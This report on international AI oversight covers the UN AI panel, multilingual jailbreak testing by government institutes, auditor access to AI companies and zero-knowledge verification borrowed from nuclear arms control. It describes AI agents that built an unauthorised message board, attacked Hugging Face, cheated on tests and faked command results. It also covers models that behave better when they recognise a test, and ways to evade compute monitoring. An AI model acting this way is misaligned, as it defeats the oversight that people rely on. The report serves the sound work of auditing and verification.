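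The brief came out about two months after the attack, while governments were still deciding how to respond. An IPCC report could not have been ready in time. But publishing quickly is also risky for a body that must not prescribe policy. The Hindustan Times described the brief as a UN call for a comprehensive review of the technology, even though the July report included a disclaimer that the panel does not speak for the UN. Governments that suspect the UN of wanting to regulate AI are unlikely to remember the disclaimer.

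Relying on public information may also distort what the panel covers. Its first brief is about an American company because that company disclosed an incident. If a developer in China or anywhere else kept a similar attack secret, the panel would not cover it, and readers could wrongly conclude that the developer had a better safety record.

### Government institutes that test the same model

The institutes in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science can produce some of the evidence that the two reports lack. The network began in San Francisco in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its first members were Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. China was not a founding member. The network took its present name in December 2025, after the American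 and British institutes had dropped "safety" from their own names.

The new name describes the work fairly well. The members run the same tests and compare results, partly because institutes that claim to measure the same thing can get different answers. They do not issue joint verdicts on whether a model is safe. In the first exercise, American, British and Singaporean testers examined Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta, for its general academic knowledge, its ability to work in several languages, and its tendency to make things up when answering questions about a text.

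Singapore's institute led a later exercise with a more ambitious design. Participants from nine members tested two open-weight models in ten languages: Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu. They translated more than 6,000 prompts designed to draw out harmful answers. The prompts covered privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property, and "jailbreaks", which are tricks for getting round a model's safeguards. Another AI model graded the answers, as did human speakers of each language.

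How well the safeguards worked varied by language and type of harm. The AI grader was also more reliable in some languages than in others, which is a serious problem for comparing countries' results.

In a hypothetical test, a model answers 1,000 questions in English and 1,000 in Telugu, and gives 50 unsafe answers in each language. In English, the grader catches 45 of the unsafe answers and wrongly flags 10 of the 950 safe ones, so it reports 55 unsafe answers. In Telugu, it catches only 35 and wrongly flags 76, so it reports 111. The model looks about twice as dangerous in Telugu, although only the grader's accuracy differs. A government that tested the model only in its own language could not detect this.

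The participants concluded that they needed translations that fit the local culture, better-tested instructions for the AI grader, and clearer guidelines for human graders. In the next exercise they tested agents, with Singapore leading the tests on fraud and leaks of sensitive information and Britain leading those on cybersecurity. They again focused on the testing method rather than the models' scores, because nobody had yet settled how to test agents.

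These modest results address a problem that any future verification body would face. If inspectors from two countries got different scores from the same model, each government could accuse the other's inspectors of bias, even if a translation or software setting had caused the difference. IAEA inspectors avoid some of these arguments because they and the operators agree on how to weigh plutonium.

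The early exercises were also easier because they used models that anyone could download, so the institutes could share them without asking a company to reveal a secret. The later exercise on agents included some closed models, but it used tasks from public benchmarks. The joint exercises have therefore shown that institutes in several allied countries can agree on a method, but not that rivals could do the same with a confidential model.

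### How a consensus turned into a split vote

The General Assembly created the UN panel without a vote in August 2025. Denmark, speaking for the EU, praised the consensus and stressed scientific independence, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*. Iraq, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, a bloc of developing countries, wanted its members to have help building expertise and a full part in deciding how the world governs AI. The text included something each group wanted, and the United States did not block it.

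The Americans did ask for a vote when the Assembly came to appoint the members.

| Date | Question | In favour | Against | Abstaining |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| August 2025 | Create the panel and the dialogue | Adopted without a vote | | |
| February 2026 | Appoint the 40 members | 117 | 2 | 2 |
| November 2026 | Approve a Russian draft on both, in committee | 79 | 57 | 47 |

Only the United States and Paraguay voted against the appointments. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and another 72 of the UN's 193 members did not vote. The American representative called the panel a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. She added that the UN should concentrate on peace, human rights and humanitarian aid instead of trying to regulate or stifle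 new technologies. AP also reported objections that authoritarian governments might influence such international bodies and that the UN had not been open about how it chose the experts.

The first complaint does not fit the panel very well, since the panel can neither regulate nor recommend regulation. It makes more sense as a worry about what the panel might lead to. Opponents of an assessment of solar geoengineering had similar fears. A panel that repeatedly reports inadequate safeguards will strengthen the case for rules even if it never proposes any.

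The worry about influence is more reasonable, but China and Russia together have only three of the panel's 40 members. The resolution allows at most two members of any nationality, and the panel has two Americans, two Chinese and one Russian. The Chinese and Russian members could still affect a chapter on a sensitive subject if few of their colleagues knew much about it.

The Group of 77 and China regretted that anyone had called a vote. Mexico defended the list of members as well balanced across disciplines, regions and levels of technological development. Ukraine supported the panel but objected to its Russian member, Andrei Neznamov, because of what it described as his close links with Russian institutions, including a leading state-owned bank. The panel's supporters also had different ideas about what it was for, and China's representative wanted it to make helping countries build up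 their AI expertise a priority.

The split in November 2026 arose over a text that Russia presented as support for the panel. The draft backed the UN as a forum where governments could discuss how AI might serve development, leaving military uses aside, and it dealt with support for the panel and the Global Dialogue, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026), which summarised a UN press release. Russian media added some details. The co-sponsors were Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua, and the 13 paragraphs included one on human rights, Kommersant reported. Sputnik's *Russia Challenges Western Grip on AI with UN Initiative* (2026) described the text as opposing the monopolisation of AI by a small group of countries and corporations. (Sputnik also counted 42 abstentions, not 47.)

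Ireland, explaining the EU's opposition, argued that the draft departed from an earlier commitment and was an attempt to influence a separate UN process on digital policy before governments had discussed the substance. That process was probably the 2027 review of the Global Digital Compact. Under the founding resolution, the co-chairs of the second Global Dialogue will consult governments on priorities for AI governance, and the results will feed into that review. According to CADE's *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue*, this provision was the most significant change from the founding resolution's previous draft. The Europeans had negotiated that order of events in 2025, so they would have had reason to resist a resolution that set out conclusions in advance.

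Other opponents gave different reasons. The United States complained that the draft favoured particular technologies and approaches. Canada, speaking also for Australia and New Zealand, said their objections were mainly procedural, and Britain pointed out that the text lacked consensus. Russia's deputy representative, Dmitry Chumakov, dismissed the Western arguments as pretexts for delay and said the resolution had no political overtones. That claim is hard to reconcile with Sputnik's own summary, which listed opposition to monopolies first.

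The 57 votes do not show opposition to the panel. Britain, Canada and the EU had all welcomed it in February, and Mexico voted for the Russian draft while asking governments to respect the existing mandates of the panel and the dialogue. But the vote gave the panel a new problem, because once governments use support for a scientific body to take sides, the losing side may see the body's findings as partisan even if the scientists have done nothing differently. The full General Assembly was due to consider the draft in December.

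### What governments asked for in late 2026

Some governments wanted much more than an annual summary. On 22 September 2026, the day after the panel's brief, the Dutch government published a statement in which leaders and ministers of 21 countries and the European Commission called for control of frontier models. Norway's prime minister headed the list of signatories, followed by Finland's president and prime minister (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*). Germany, Canada, Australia, Spain, the Netherlands and Singapore also signed.

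The signatories wanted developers to test models before release and to give qualified outside experts enough access to judge the risks. They asked governments to coordinate their standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also wanted UN members to consider a new international body that would set standards, verify compliance, and call states together when AI abilities crossed agreed thresholds. The UN panel has no mandate to verify compliance.

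The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India did not sign. The United States and China matter most because their companies develop nearly all the leading general-purpose models. A body created by the signatories alone could test models sold in their markets, and a large enough group of customers might persuade a developer to cooperate. But the body could not inspect a laboratory in California or Hangzhou without permission. Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, had said that week that he wanted to broker a global agreement on AI during Britain's coming G20 presidency, so his absence from the list did not mean he opposed the idea.

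Two months later, on 23 November, the UN and Barbados held a summit on AI safety in Bridgetown. The Times of Israel's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026) reported that Secretary-General António Guterres asked governments to develop, within a year, a multilateral framework for managing AI risks with "independent and credible oversight". WAM's *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026) lists his more practical proposals: comparable assessments, common terminology, shared lessons from serious incidents, and help for countries to test AI in local conditions. The network's trouble with translations and graders suggests that comparable assessments alone would take considerable work.

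The Russian draft divided the UN committee that same week. Canada, Australia and Norway, which had all signed the September call for a possible international oversight body, voted against the draft. They disagreed with Russia about what the UN's role should be and when governments should decide it, but they evidently did not object to a UN role as such.

None of these statements obliges a developer to do anything. The September call is a political declaration, and Guterres can only propose a framework. General Assembly resolutions can create UN bodies and set their rules, as they did for the UN panel, whose members must disclose conflicts of interest. But resolutions do not normally bind states in what they do outside the UN, and they do not bind companies. A company's legal duties come from domestic or regional law, such as the EU's AI Act, which requires developers of the most capable general-purpose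 models on the European market to evaluate them and report serious incidents.

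## What must an assessor see inside an AI company, and why is it refused?

A developer can meet a duty to evaluate its models by running the tests itself and writing up the results. An outsider who wants to check those results needs access to something the developer controls, and how much access they need depends on the claim they are checking.

| What the assessor gets | A claim it can support | A claim it cannot support |
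| --- | --- | --- |
| Published documents | The developer says it ran a test and got a certain result | The result is accurate and nothing is missing |
| Black-box access | The product gave dangerous answers to these questions | It would not do so for other questions |
| A version without safeguards | The underlying model has a dangerous ability | Users of the normal product could reach it |
| White-box access | A stronger attack or some retraining brings out a hidden ability | The developer's training choices caused a behaviour |
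| Training records and logs | The model took these steps, and training had rewarded similar ones | Nothing happened that the records leave out |
| Interviews with staff | People knew certain things and made certain decisions | Their accounts are true, unless records back them up |

Getting more of one kind of access does not give an assessor the others. An assessor who can examine every weight in a model may know nothing about what the developer's safety team discussed, and one who has thousands of logs may not be allowed to run the model.

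### Why questions and answers may not be enough

Black-box access only lets an assessor send inputs to a model and read its outputs. White-box access also lets the assessor examine the model's weights and internal activity. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) argued that black-box tests are too weak for serious scrutiny. As far as the public knew, outside auditors of the leading private models had until then received little more than black-box access.

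Nobody can try more than a tiny fraction of the possible inputs, so black-box testers have to guess which ones matter and may miss rare failures. An auditor with white-box access can calculate which changes to an input make a bad answer more likely. The auditor can also train the model a little further (fine-tuning) to see whether it has a dangerous ability that it normally doesn't show.

Black-box testers also can't separate a model from the filters around it. If a filter blocks a question about a virus, testers learn that the product is hard to misuse, but not whether the model would answer without the filter, as it could be run by a thief who copied the weights. A developer that knows the test questions can also train the model to answer them well without fixing the underlying flaw. Casper and colleagues therefore also wanted auditors to see training data, code and internal test results.

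*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends black-box access as the necessary minimum because it gives concrete evidence about the actual system, works for any design, and carries fewer risks than deeper access. The paper also considers when stronger access is needed, so the two papers are closer than their titles suggest. But it claims that black-box results are guaranteed to match how the system behaves in practice, which is doubtful if the system can detect that it is being tested.

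*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, a 2025 paper led by researchers at Anthropic, tested the value of deeper access more directly. The researchers trained a model to pursue an objective they kept secret, then asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. The three teams with access to the weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only query the model, failed. This supports Casper and colleagues, though four teams are very few. Because the successful teams had both the weights and the data, the result doesn't show which an assessor should ask for first.

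### Models that recognise a test

In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) asked models to judge which of 1,000 prompts and transcripts, drawn from 61 datasets, came from tests and which came from real use. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and people scored 0.92, where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect judgement scores 1. A score of 0.83 means that, given one test and one real conversation, the model would rate the test as more test-like about 83% of the time. Newer models may well have caught up with people, since the UN panel found in July 2026 that leading systems were getting better at recognising tests.

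This matters because models can behave differently when they recognise a test. OpenAI and Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, found in 2025 that training OpenAI's o3 model to stop secretly breaking rules cut the rate of such behaviour in their tests from 13% to 0.4%. But o3 often wrote in its reasoning that it might be in a test, and further experiments showed that models broke the rules less when they believed they were. The researchers could not say how much of the improvement would remain outside tests.

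An example with invented numbers shows how much this could mislead an assessor. Suppose a model breaks a rule in 10% of real tasks but never when it recognises a test. If it recognises four out of five tests, the assessor will see it break the rule in only 2% of them. Running more tests would make that estimate more precise without bringing it closer to 10%.

Apollo Research (2026) argues that without deeper access, governments and outside evaluators may soon struggle to make or verify rigorous claims about loss of control. Apollo earns its income from evaluations, so it would benefit from better access. But its experiment with OpenAI supports the argument. Both the model's behaviour and its reasoning indicated that something was wrong with the scores, and developers often do not show customers a model's full reasoning.

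### By invitation in Britain, by law in the EU

The UK AI Security Institute has tested many frontier models before release, but only because their developers agreed. In the weeks before Anthropic launched its Fable 5 model in June 2026, the institute, the US government and private testers spent thousands of hours in total trying to break the model's safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026).

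Three months later, Anthropic reportedly launched a more powerful model, Mythos 5.1, without first giving it to the institute. TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* cites the *Financial Times* as reporting that comparable American organisations did get the model, and that this was the first time a developer had kept a major model from the British institute before launch. Anthropic did not publicly explain its decision. The institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release only days earlier, so Anthropic's decision may have been an exception. The campaigner Ed Newton-Rex nevertheless concluded that an institute "has no teeth" if it relies on companies to volunteer their models.

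Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose AI models. It can require a developer to provide documents and information. If these are not enough, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can ask for access to the source code. A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

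These powers have gaps. Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, developers should give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, but the code does not define the term. The AI Act also largely exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market. A model that a company uses only for its own research may therefore not be covered by these powers, even if it is the company's most dangerous one.

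European officials have also had to negotiate for access. Anthropic offered the EU its Mythos model in early June after weeks of talks, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026), but an American order cut off access days later. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, began testing Mythos 5 in September. By then Anthropic had released a successor, which TNW reported ENISA still did not have.

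### Six days at OpenAI

Outsiders got a much closer look after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. Two people from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, worked at OpenAI's offices for six days over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. They describe their access and findings in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

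The investigators read, or had software read, about 1,300 transcripts that contained the agents' reasoning as well as their actions. They also had more than 70,000 messages and files from a message board that the agents had set up without permission. About 1,200 agents had used this board, although OpenAI meant to keep them isolated from one another, and around 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many had received impossible test tasks, so they looked for ways to cheat. Black-box testing afterwards could not have established their main motive for the attack, which seemed to be to learn how the automatic scorer worked rather than to steal the answers.

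OpenAI at first gave the investigators only about 285 transcripts, which it chose by searching for signs of the intrusion. When the investigators reported that this limited what they could conclude, OpenAI gave them a much larger set. They checked it by picking 100 messages at random from the board and looking in the set for the agents that wrote them. They concluded that the agents in the set were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board, but that the set held only a little over 90% of that activity because many transcripts had gaps. This check does not rely on the company's word that nothing is missing, and other assessors could use it wherever a company keeps two records of the same events.

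The access still had serious limits:

- The investigators could not run the unreleased model behind about 95% of the agents. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it, and stated that its own researchers could not use it either.
- They could not search OpenAI's systems themselves and had to ask for data, though OpenAI met several of their requests.
- They had far too much text to read, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it. Copies of the same model had taken part in the attack. It made mistakes, and METR could not rule out that it had lied.
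- In about 7% of the transcripts, agents had faked the result of at least one command. The fakes that the investigators found were small experiments, but a better one would have been harder to spot.

OpenAI and the investigators also agreed in advance on seven questions, including one that OpenAI had asked for. The questions did not cover whether the safeguards had worked, whether the attack was part of a wider pattern, or how training had produced the behaviour. An OpenAI researcher mentioned that training had taught the agents to collaborate in some situations, which might explain why so many of them joined the attack, but the investigators could not pursue this.

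Training records could have helped test the UN panel's claim that the agents' goals were misaligned. METR had proposed tracing such behaviour to particular training runs, and estimated that a full investigation could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder.

OpenAI could remove any non-public information before publication, and it commented on emphasis and tone. It let the investigators quote only thirty passages of raw reasoning, although their private version contained more than a hundred. In return, they could state at the top of the published version whether OpenAI had removed anything important without saying so, and they said it had not. METR took no payment, but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for the analysis.

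METR's investigators knew that a damaging report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in again, and they acknowledged that this affected some of their decisions in drafting and negotiating the text. They stood by their conclusions. But any assessor that needs a company's invitation faces the same pressure, and many would be less open about it.

### Evaluators with a desk at Anthropic

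In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed bringing outside evaluators into AI companies with access much like an employee's. OpenAI promised to do the same. Smaller experiments had already taken place. In May the interviewer Rob Wiblin described how a tester had spent three weeks inside Anthropic, imagining he was an evil version of its Claude model, to find out what such a model could get away with. An outsider with black-box access could not have tested the company's internal defences this way.

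The first evaluator Anthropic named was the consultancy Accenture. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that Anthropic and Accenture had run a joint business group since December 2025 and that Anthropic would pay for the work. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with the companies they assess.

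METR's arrangement, which Anthropic announced on 15 October, looks stronger. Six METR employees received company laptops, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that they can publish without prior approval. Anthropic can still insist on narrow redactions, but METR may publicly dispute them without revealing the redacted material. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic has also encouraged its staff to talk to METR's team as they would to colleagues working on AI risk.

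Anthropic gives other evaluators less access than it gives METR. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* describes three tiers of access, with METR alone in the highest. The biosecurity group SecureBio is in the lowest and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. SecureBio needs Anthropic's permission to publish, so if it publishes nothing, readers will not be able to tell whether that is because it found nothing.

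Even METR cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture. Customer data matters for judging whether an AI model helped an amateur make a virus, because most of the evidence would be in a customer's conversations. METR could examine Anthropic's procedures for catching such a user, but probably not the case itself.

A declaration issued in Paris on 9 November, signed by both companies and governments, does not commit the companies to giving anyone more access than before. In Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), the developers that signed, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft, agreed to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and "consistent with existing practices and arrangements". Nine governments signed, including Britain, France and Japan, but the United States and China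 did not.

### Which refusals are reasonable?

Companies have good reasons to keep some trade secrets, but they may also call evidence about risk a trade secret. OpenAI cited intellectual property when it removed details of how it had trained and used the main model in the Hugging Face attack. Those details might have helped competitors, but they might also have helped anyone trying to find out why the agents misbehaved. The concern about competitors seems a better reason to limit what an assessor publishes than what the assessor sees, but companies have tried to limit both. Casper and colleagues recall that Google, lobbying over a draft of the EU's AI Act in 2021, made what they call an unsubstantiated claim that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than direct access to its source code.

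The risk of theft is a strong reason not to send an assessor a copy of a model's weights, but a much weaker reason to refuse white-box tests. In Casper and colleagues' comparison of access levels, an auditor who cannot copy the weights can still use every white-box technique listed if the developer lets the auditor's programs run on the model. The arrangement has to be secure, because more people and connections create more ways in for a thief. Engineers are also working on ways to check some claims without exposing the secrets behind them.

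Dangerous information is hard to handle because assessors often need the version of a model that the public should not have. At OpenAI, filters against hacking at first interfered with METR's attempts to analyse a hacking incident. OpenAI then let METR's team use GPT-5.6 Sol without those filters, which METR called crucial. A recipe for a pathogen would need stricter handling than a hacking log. Such danger is a reason to vet assessors and control what information leaves the site, but it does not explain why a company would withhold, say, the number of times its safeguards failed.

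Legal liability is a less discussed reason for refusing access. A company that lets outsiders document its mistakes may be creating evidence for a lawsuit or a regulator, and the US Federal Trade Commission was already investigating AI companies when these access arrangements were being negotiated. Some limits on access are easy to defend, since a company must protect its customers' privacy. But a company's lawyers could also make an embarrassing document harder to obtain by arguing that it is privileged, and an outsider who cannot read it will struggle to challenge that claim. Aviation partly avoids the liability problem by separating safety investigations, which look for causes, from legal proceedings over blame.

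### When the company agrees and its government does not

When access is refused on national security grounds, the refusal may come from a government rather than the company. On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the US government ordered it to cut off access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company could not check users' nationality in real time, so it shut the models down for everyone.

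The Commerce Department's letter required a licence for any export of the models or transfer to a foreign person, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). An official told Axios that the department acted after another company claimed to have bypassed Mythos's safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) instead reports that Amazon researchers got Fable, not Mythos, to identify software flaws and show how to exploit one of them. Anthropic found that several weaker models could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tested could reproduce the demonstration.

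Foreign governments had a direct interest in knowing who was right, because the same weakness could have exposed their own computers to attack. But while the order was in force, the British institute's foreign staff could not lawfully run the models to find out, even though the institute had helped test Fable's safeguards a few weeks earlier. TNW's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban* relays a newspaper report that Britain asked for an exemption and was refused, but that account is disputed.

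The US government allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to selected American organisations on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. The models had been unavailable to most users for 18 days (Biometric Update, *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?*). Anthropic strengthened Fable's safeguards and promised to expand the US government's early access to future models and to provide staff to help its testers. Anthropic's announcement included no equivalent promise to foreign institutes.

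The order would have stopped nearly any international body from working, though it was not aimed at assessors. Most of the UN panel's 40 members are not American, for example, so they could not have used Fable 5 even as ordinary customers. A contract with Anthropic would not have helped, because the company was complying with a legal order that it publicly opposed.

An international assessor therefore needs a commitment from the developer's government as well as from the developer. The Chemical Weapons Convention binds states, which must make sure that inspectors can enter private plants on their territory. The United States accepted this obligation for its chemical companies but has made no such commitment for its AI developers.

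## Can a claim be checked without revealing the secret behind it?

Governments and companies would more readily admit an inspector who could check their claims without learning their secrets. Weapons scientists have worked on this problem for decades, because an inspector who confirms that a nuclear warhead is genuine must not learn how to build one.

Treaties between the United States and Russia have mostly avoided the problem by focusing on missiles and bombers. No state has yet tried to prove to a treaty partner that it has dismantled a warhead, as Kowitt, Moore and colleagues (2026) point out in *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier*. If a future treaty required such proof, inspectors would need to know that a sealed container held a real warhead. Otherwise, the owner could hand over dummies and keep the weapons.

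Measuring the object directly would reveal too much. In 1989 the Soviet Union let American scientists record the gamma radiation from one of its nuclear weapons. The scientists' publications are probably still the most precise public information about how a real weapon is built, according to *Reconstructions of Single Pixel X-Ray Transforms with Applications in Nuclear-Disarmament Verification* (2026).

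### A box with a green light and a red light

An information barrier is a device that measures something secret but releases only an agreed answer, such as a green light for a genuine warhead and a red light for anything else. Glaser, Barak and Goldston explain in *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol* (2012) that both sides have to trust the device. The owner needs to be sure that it does not leak the measurements, and the inspector that it does not show green for everything. The inspector has particular reason to worry because the device will probably stay with the owner before the inspection.

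Modern electronics make this trust hard to achieve. A barrier may contain chips with millions of components about 50 nanometres across, which Kowitt and colleagues note are too small for X-ray images to resolve. Neither side can rule out that the other has hidden an extra circuit among them.

The two sides must also agree on what the device should look for. It could check a few attributes, such as whether the object contains at least a certain mass of plutonium. Russia, the United States and the IAEA worked on such a system between 1996 and 2002. But once the two sides set a minimum, the owner knows how much plutonium it could remove without turning the light red.

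The alternative is to compare each object with a warhead that both sides accept as real. *A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances* (Engel and Danagoulian, 2019) describes one way to get such a warhead. Inspectors arrive unannounced at a missile base and pick a deployed weapon at random, and both sides guard it from then on. A country is unlikely to put dummies on the missiles it relies on for its defence. Comparing objects with a real warhead can catch much smaller changes than checking a list of attributes, but it needs far more detailed measurements, so a leak would do more damage.

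### Checking a warhead without recording its secrets

A zero-knowledge proof lets one party convince another that a claim is true without revealing anything else. Philippe, Barak and Glaser (2015) trace the idea to the computer scientists Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff in the 1980s.

Glaser and colleagues use marbles to explain how a claim can be checked without revealing the secret behind it. Alice has two bags and wants to prove to Bob that they hold the same number of marbles, without telling him the number. She prepares ten pairs of buckets. For each pair, she chooses a secret number and puts that many marbles in both buckets. Bob picks nine pairs and checks that they match. Alice then empties one bag into each bucket of the remaining pair. If the totals are equal, Bob can be fairly confident that the bags held the same number, but he can't tell how many of the marbles in each bucket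 came from a bag.

The same three researchers developed the method for warheads in *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (*Nature*, 2014). A beam of neutrons passes through the warhead to an array of detectors. Some parts of the warhead stop more neutrons than others, so the counts would normally form a picture of the secret interior. To prevent this, the owner secretly preloads each detector with the number of counts the warhead will remove.

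Suppose, using invented numbers, that a detector would count 1,000 neutrons with nothing in the way and 700 with a genuine warhead in front of it. The owner preloads the detector with 300 counts, so a genuine warhead brings the total to about 1,000. A fake that let through only 600 neutrons would bring it to about 900. The standard deviation of such counts is roughly the square root of their average, or about 32 here, so 900 is about three standard deviations low. A genuine warhead would produce a reading that low less than once in a thousand readings. With a thousand detectors, however, one could easily read that low by chance, so the two sides would agree in advance on a statistical test of the whole array.

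The inspector learns nothing about the warhead's design from a pass, because every detector reads about 1,000 whatever the design is. She knew before she arrived that a genuine warhead would produce these readings, and could have written down a similar list at home. A total of 1,000 could be 500 from the warhead and 500 from the preload, or any other split.

The random variation in the readings must not reveal the secret either. If the owner preloaded exactly 300 counts every time, only the 700 from the warhead would vary, and the readings would scatter by about 26 instead of 32. An inspector with enough readings could calculate the 700 from that scatter. The owner avoids this by also using a neutron beam to preload the detectors, so the preload varies randomly like any other count.

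The owner might try to cheat by preloading 400 counts for a fake that lets through 600. To catch this, the inspector randomly assigns one set of preloaded detectors to the reference warhead and the other to the object under test. If the owner has prepared one honest set and one dishonest set, the inspector has a 50% chance of swapping them. The reference would then read 1,100 and the fake 900. If the owner makes both sets dishonest, the reference will read 1,100 either way.

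Repeating the test with new random choices makes this kind of cheating very risky. After five rounds, a cheat has only a 1 in 32 chance of having escaped detection, and Glaser and Goldston (2015) put the inspector's confidence at 95%. A cheat also risks revealing secrets, because a failed test discloses something about the objects.

### From metal cubes to uranium

In *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification*, Philippe, Goldston and colleagues (2016) tested the method on arrangements of aluminium and steel cubes. Their detectors held tiny droplets that form visible bubbles when neutrons hit them, so they had no electronics to tamper with. When the cubes matched the reference, the seven detectors gave bubble counts scattered around 1,200, as the theory predicted.

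The researchers then altered the arrangement in four ways. The test easily detected when they swapped the cubes from left to right, added a steel cube or removed one. Replacing one steel cube with aluminium was harder to detect. In that case, chance alone would produce a difference as large as the one they measured about 1.3% of the time, so they suggested repeating the test or using a stricter one.

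Fast neutrons also pass through different isotopes in similar ways, so an owner might be able to substitute a less valuable grade of plutonium without being detected. Engel and Danagoulian used slower neutrons, which each isotope absorbs at its own characteristic energies. They masked the measurement by passing the beam through a filter whose composition only the owner would know. Using molybdenum and tungsten in place of plutonium, they could distinguish different mixtures after about five minutes per object. A fake with the wrong shape passed when measured head-on but failed when turned by 45 or 90 degrees. Explosives block most of these slow neutrons, though, so someone would have to remove the plutonium core from a warhead before testing it.

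Kowitt and colleagues have since built an information barrier without any digital electronics. It has about 500 common parts, mostly around a centimetre in size, and only 15 of them handle the raw signal from the detector. Either side could X-ray the parts or cut them open. In a test on uranium metal, the device distinguished highly enriched from depleted samples by six standard deviations.

The inspectors could also bring several copies of the device and let the owner destroy all but two. If two copies out of ten had secret modifications, the chance that both would survive would be one in 45. But Kowitt and colleagues have not yet tested their device on plutonium or on fakes with the wrong shape. The two sides would also still have to check the detector, the cables and the power supply.

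### Fingerprints, sealed computers and training records

Checking that two AI models are identical is easier than checking that two warheads are, because a model is a file that a computer can compare exactly. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of characters that works like a fingerprint. Changing a single weight gives a completely different fingerprint, and nobody can practically reconstruct the weights from the fingerprint or make another file with the same one. A developer can therefore hand over the fingerprint to fix which model it means without revealing the model, which cryptographers call a commitment. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025) proposes a chain of commitments as a "passport" that follows each warhead through its life.

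The assessor also needs a way to test the hidden model. A trusted execution environment is a protected part of a computer that keeps programs and data secret even from the computer's owner. It can also produce a signed record of which program it ran. The assessor could run a test there on the developer's model without seeing the model's weights or showing the developer the test questions.

Some rules concern how a developer trained a model, such as how much computing power or which data it used. To let others check this, the developer can save copies of the model's weights at regular intervals, along with the data and settings. A checker picks an interval, repeats that part of the training from the earlier copy, and sees whether the result matches the later copy.

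*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) gives the arithmetic for spot checks like this. If one record in 1,000 is false, 3,200 random checks have a 96% chance of finding at least one. The number of checks needed does not depend on how many records there are, so monitoring even a huge data centre could be practical. But if only one record in a million were false, the same 3,200 checks would have about a 0.3% chance of finding one. Computers can also give slightly different answers when they repeat a large calculation, so a checker has to allow for small differences, and a cheat might hide something within that allowance.

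Finally, a developer could use its computers for work it never declared. Checkers could look for this by accounting for computing time, much as the IAEA accounts for plutonium. Suppose a data centre has 10,000 AI chips, which provide 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If the checkers can confirm that declared work used 6.8 million of those, the other 400,000 are unexplained. That is equivalent to running the whole data centre for 40 hours, which would be enough for some forbidden training runs but not others.

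These accounts have errors of their own. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) explains that chips often repeat calculations during training to save memory, which can add 50% to the number of operations in a run. A cheat could claim to have repeated calculations and spend the time on something else. Measuring the electricity supply can't show for certain whether this happened, because some operations use much less energy than others. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) finds that power measurements alone place only a weak limit on hidden computation. The limit becomes much tighter if inspectors can also re-run the declared work under known conditions.

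Cankaya and colleagues would instead monitor the cables that connect a data centre to the outside world. Their proposed device takes fingerprints of all the data going in or out and sends only those fingerprints to the inspectors. The inspectors can later pick some of them and require the owner to submit the matching data to a secure facility for checking. Simple optical splitters let the owner see exactly what the inspectors receive, so the two sides do not have to trust the same processor. The device would not stop a secret computation, but it would make the results harder to get out. It also relies on someone physically checking that the building has no other connection.

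### One test from start to finish

Suppose a rule says that developers may not release a model that does too well on a confidential virology test. Putting these tools together, a verification body could check a model without seeing it:

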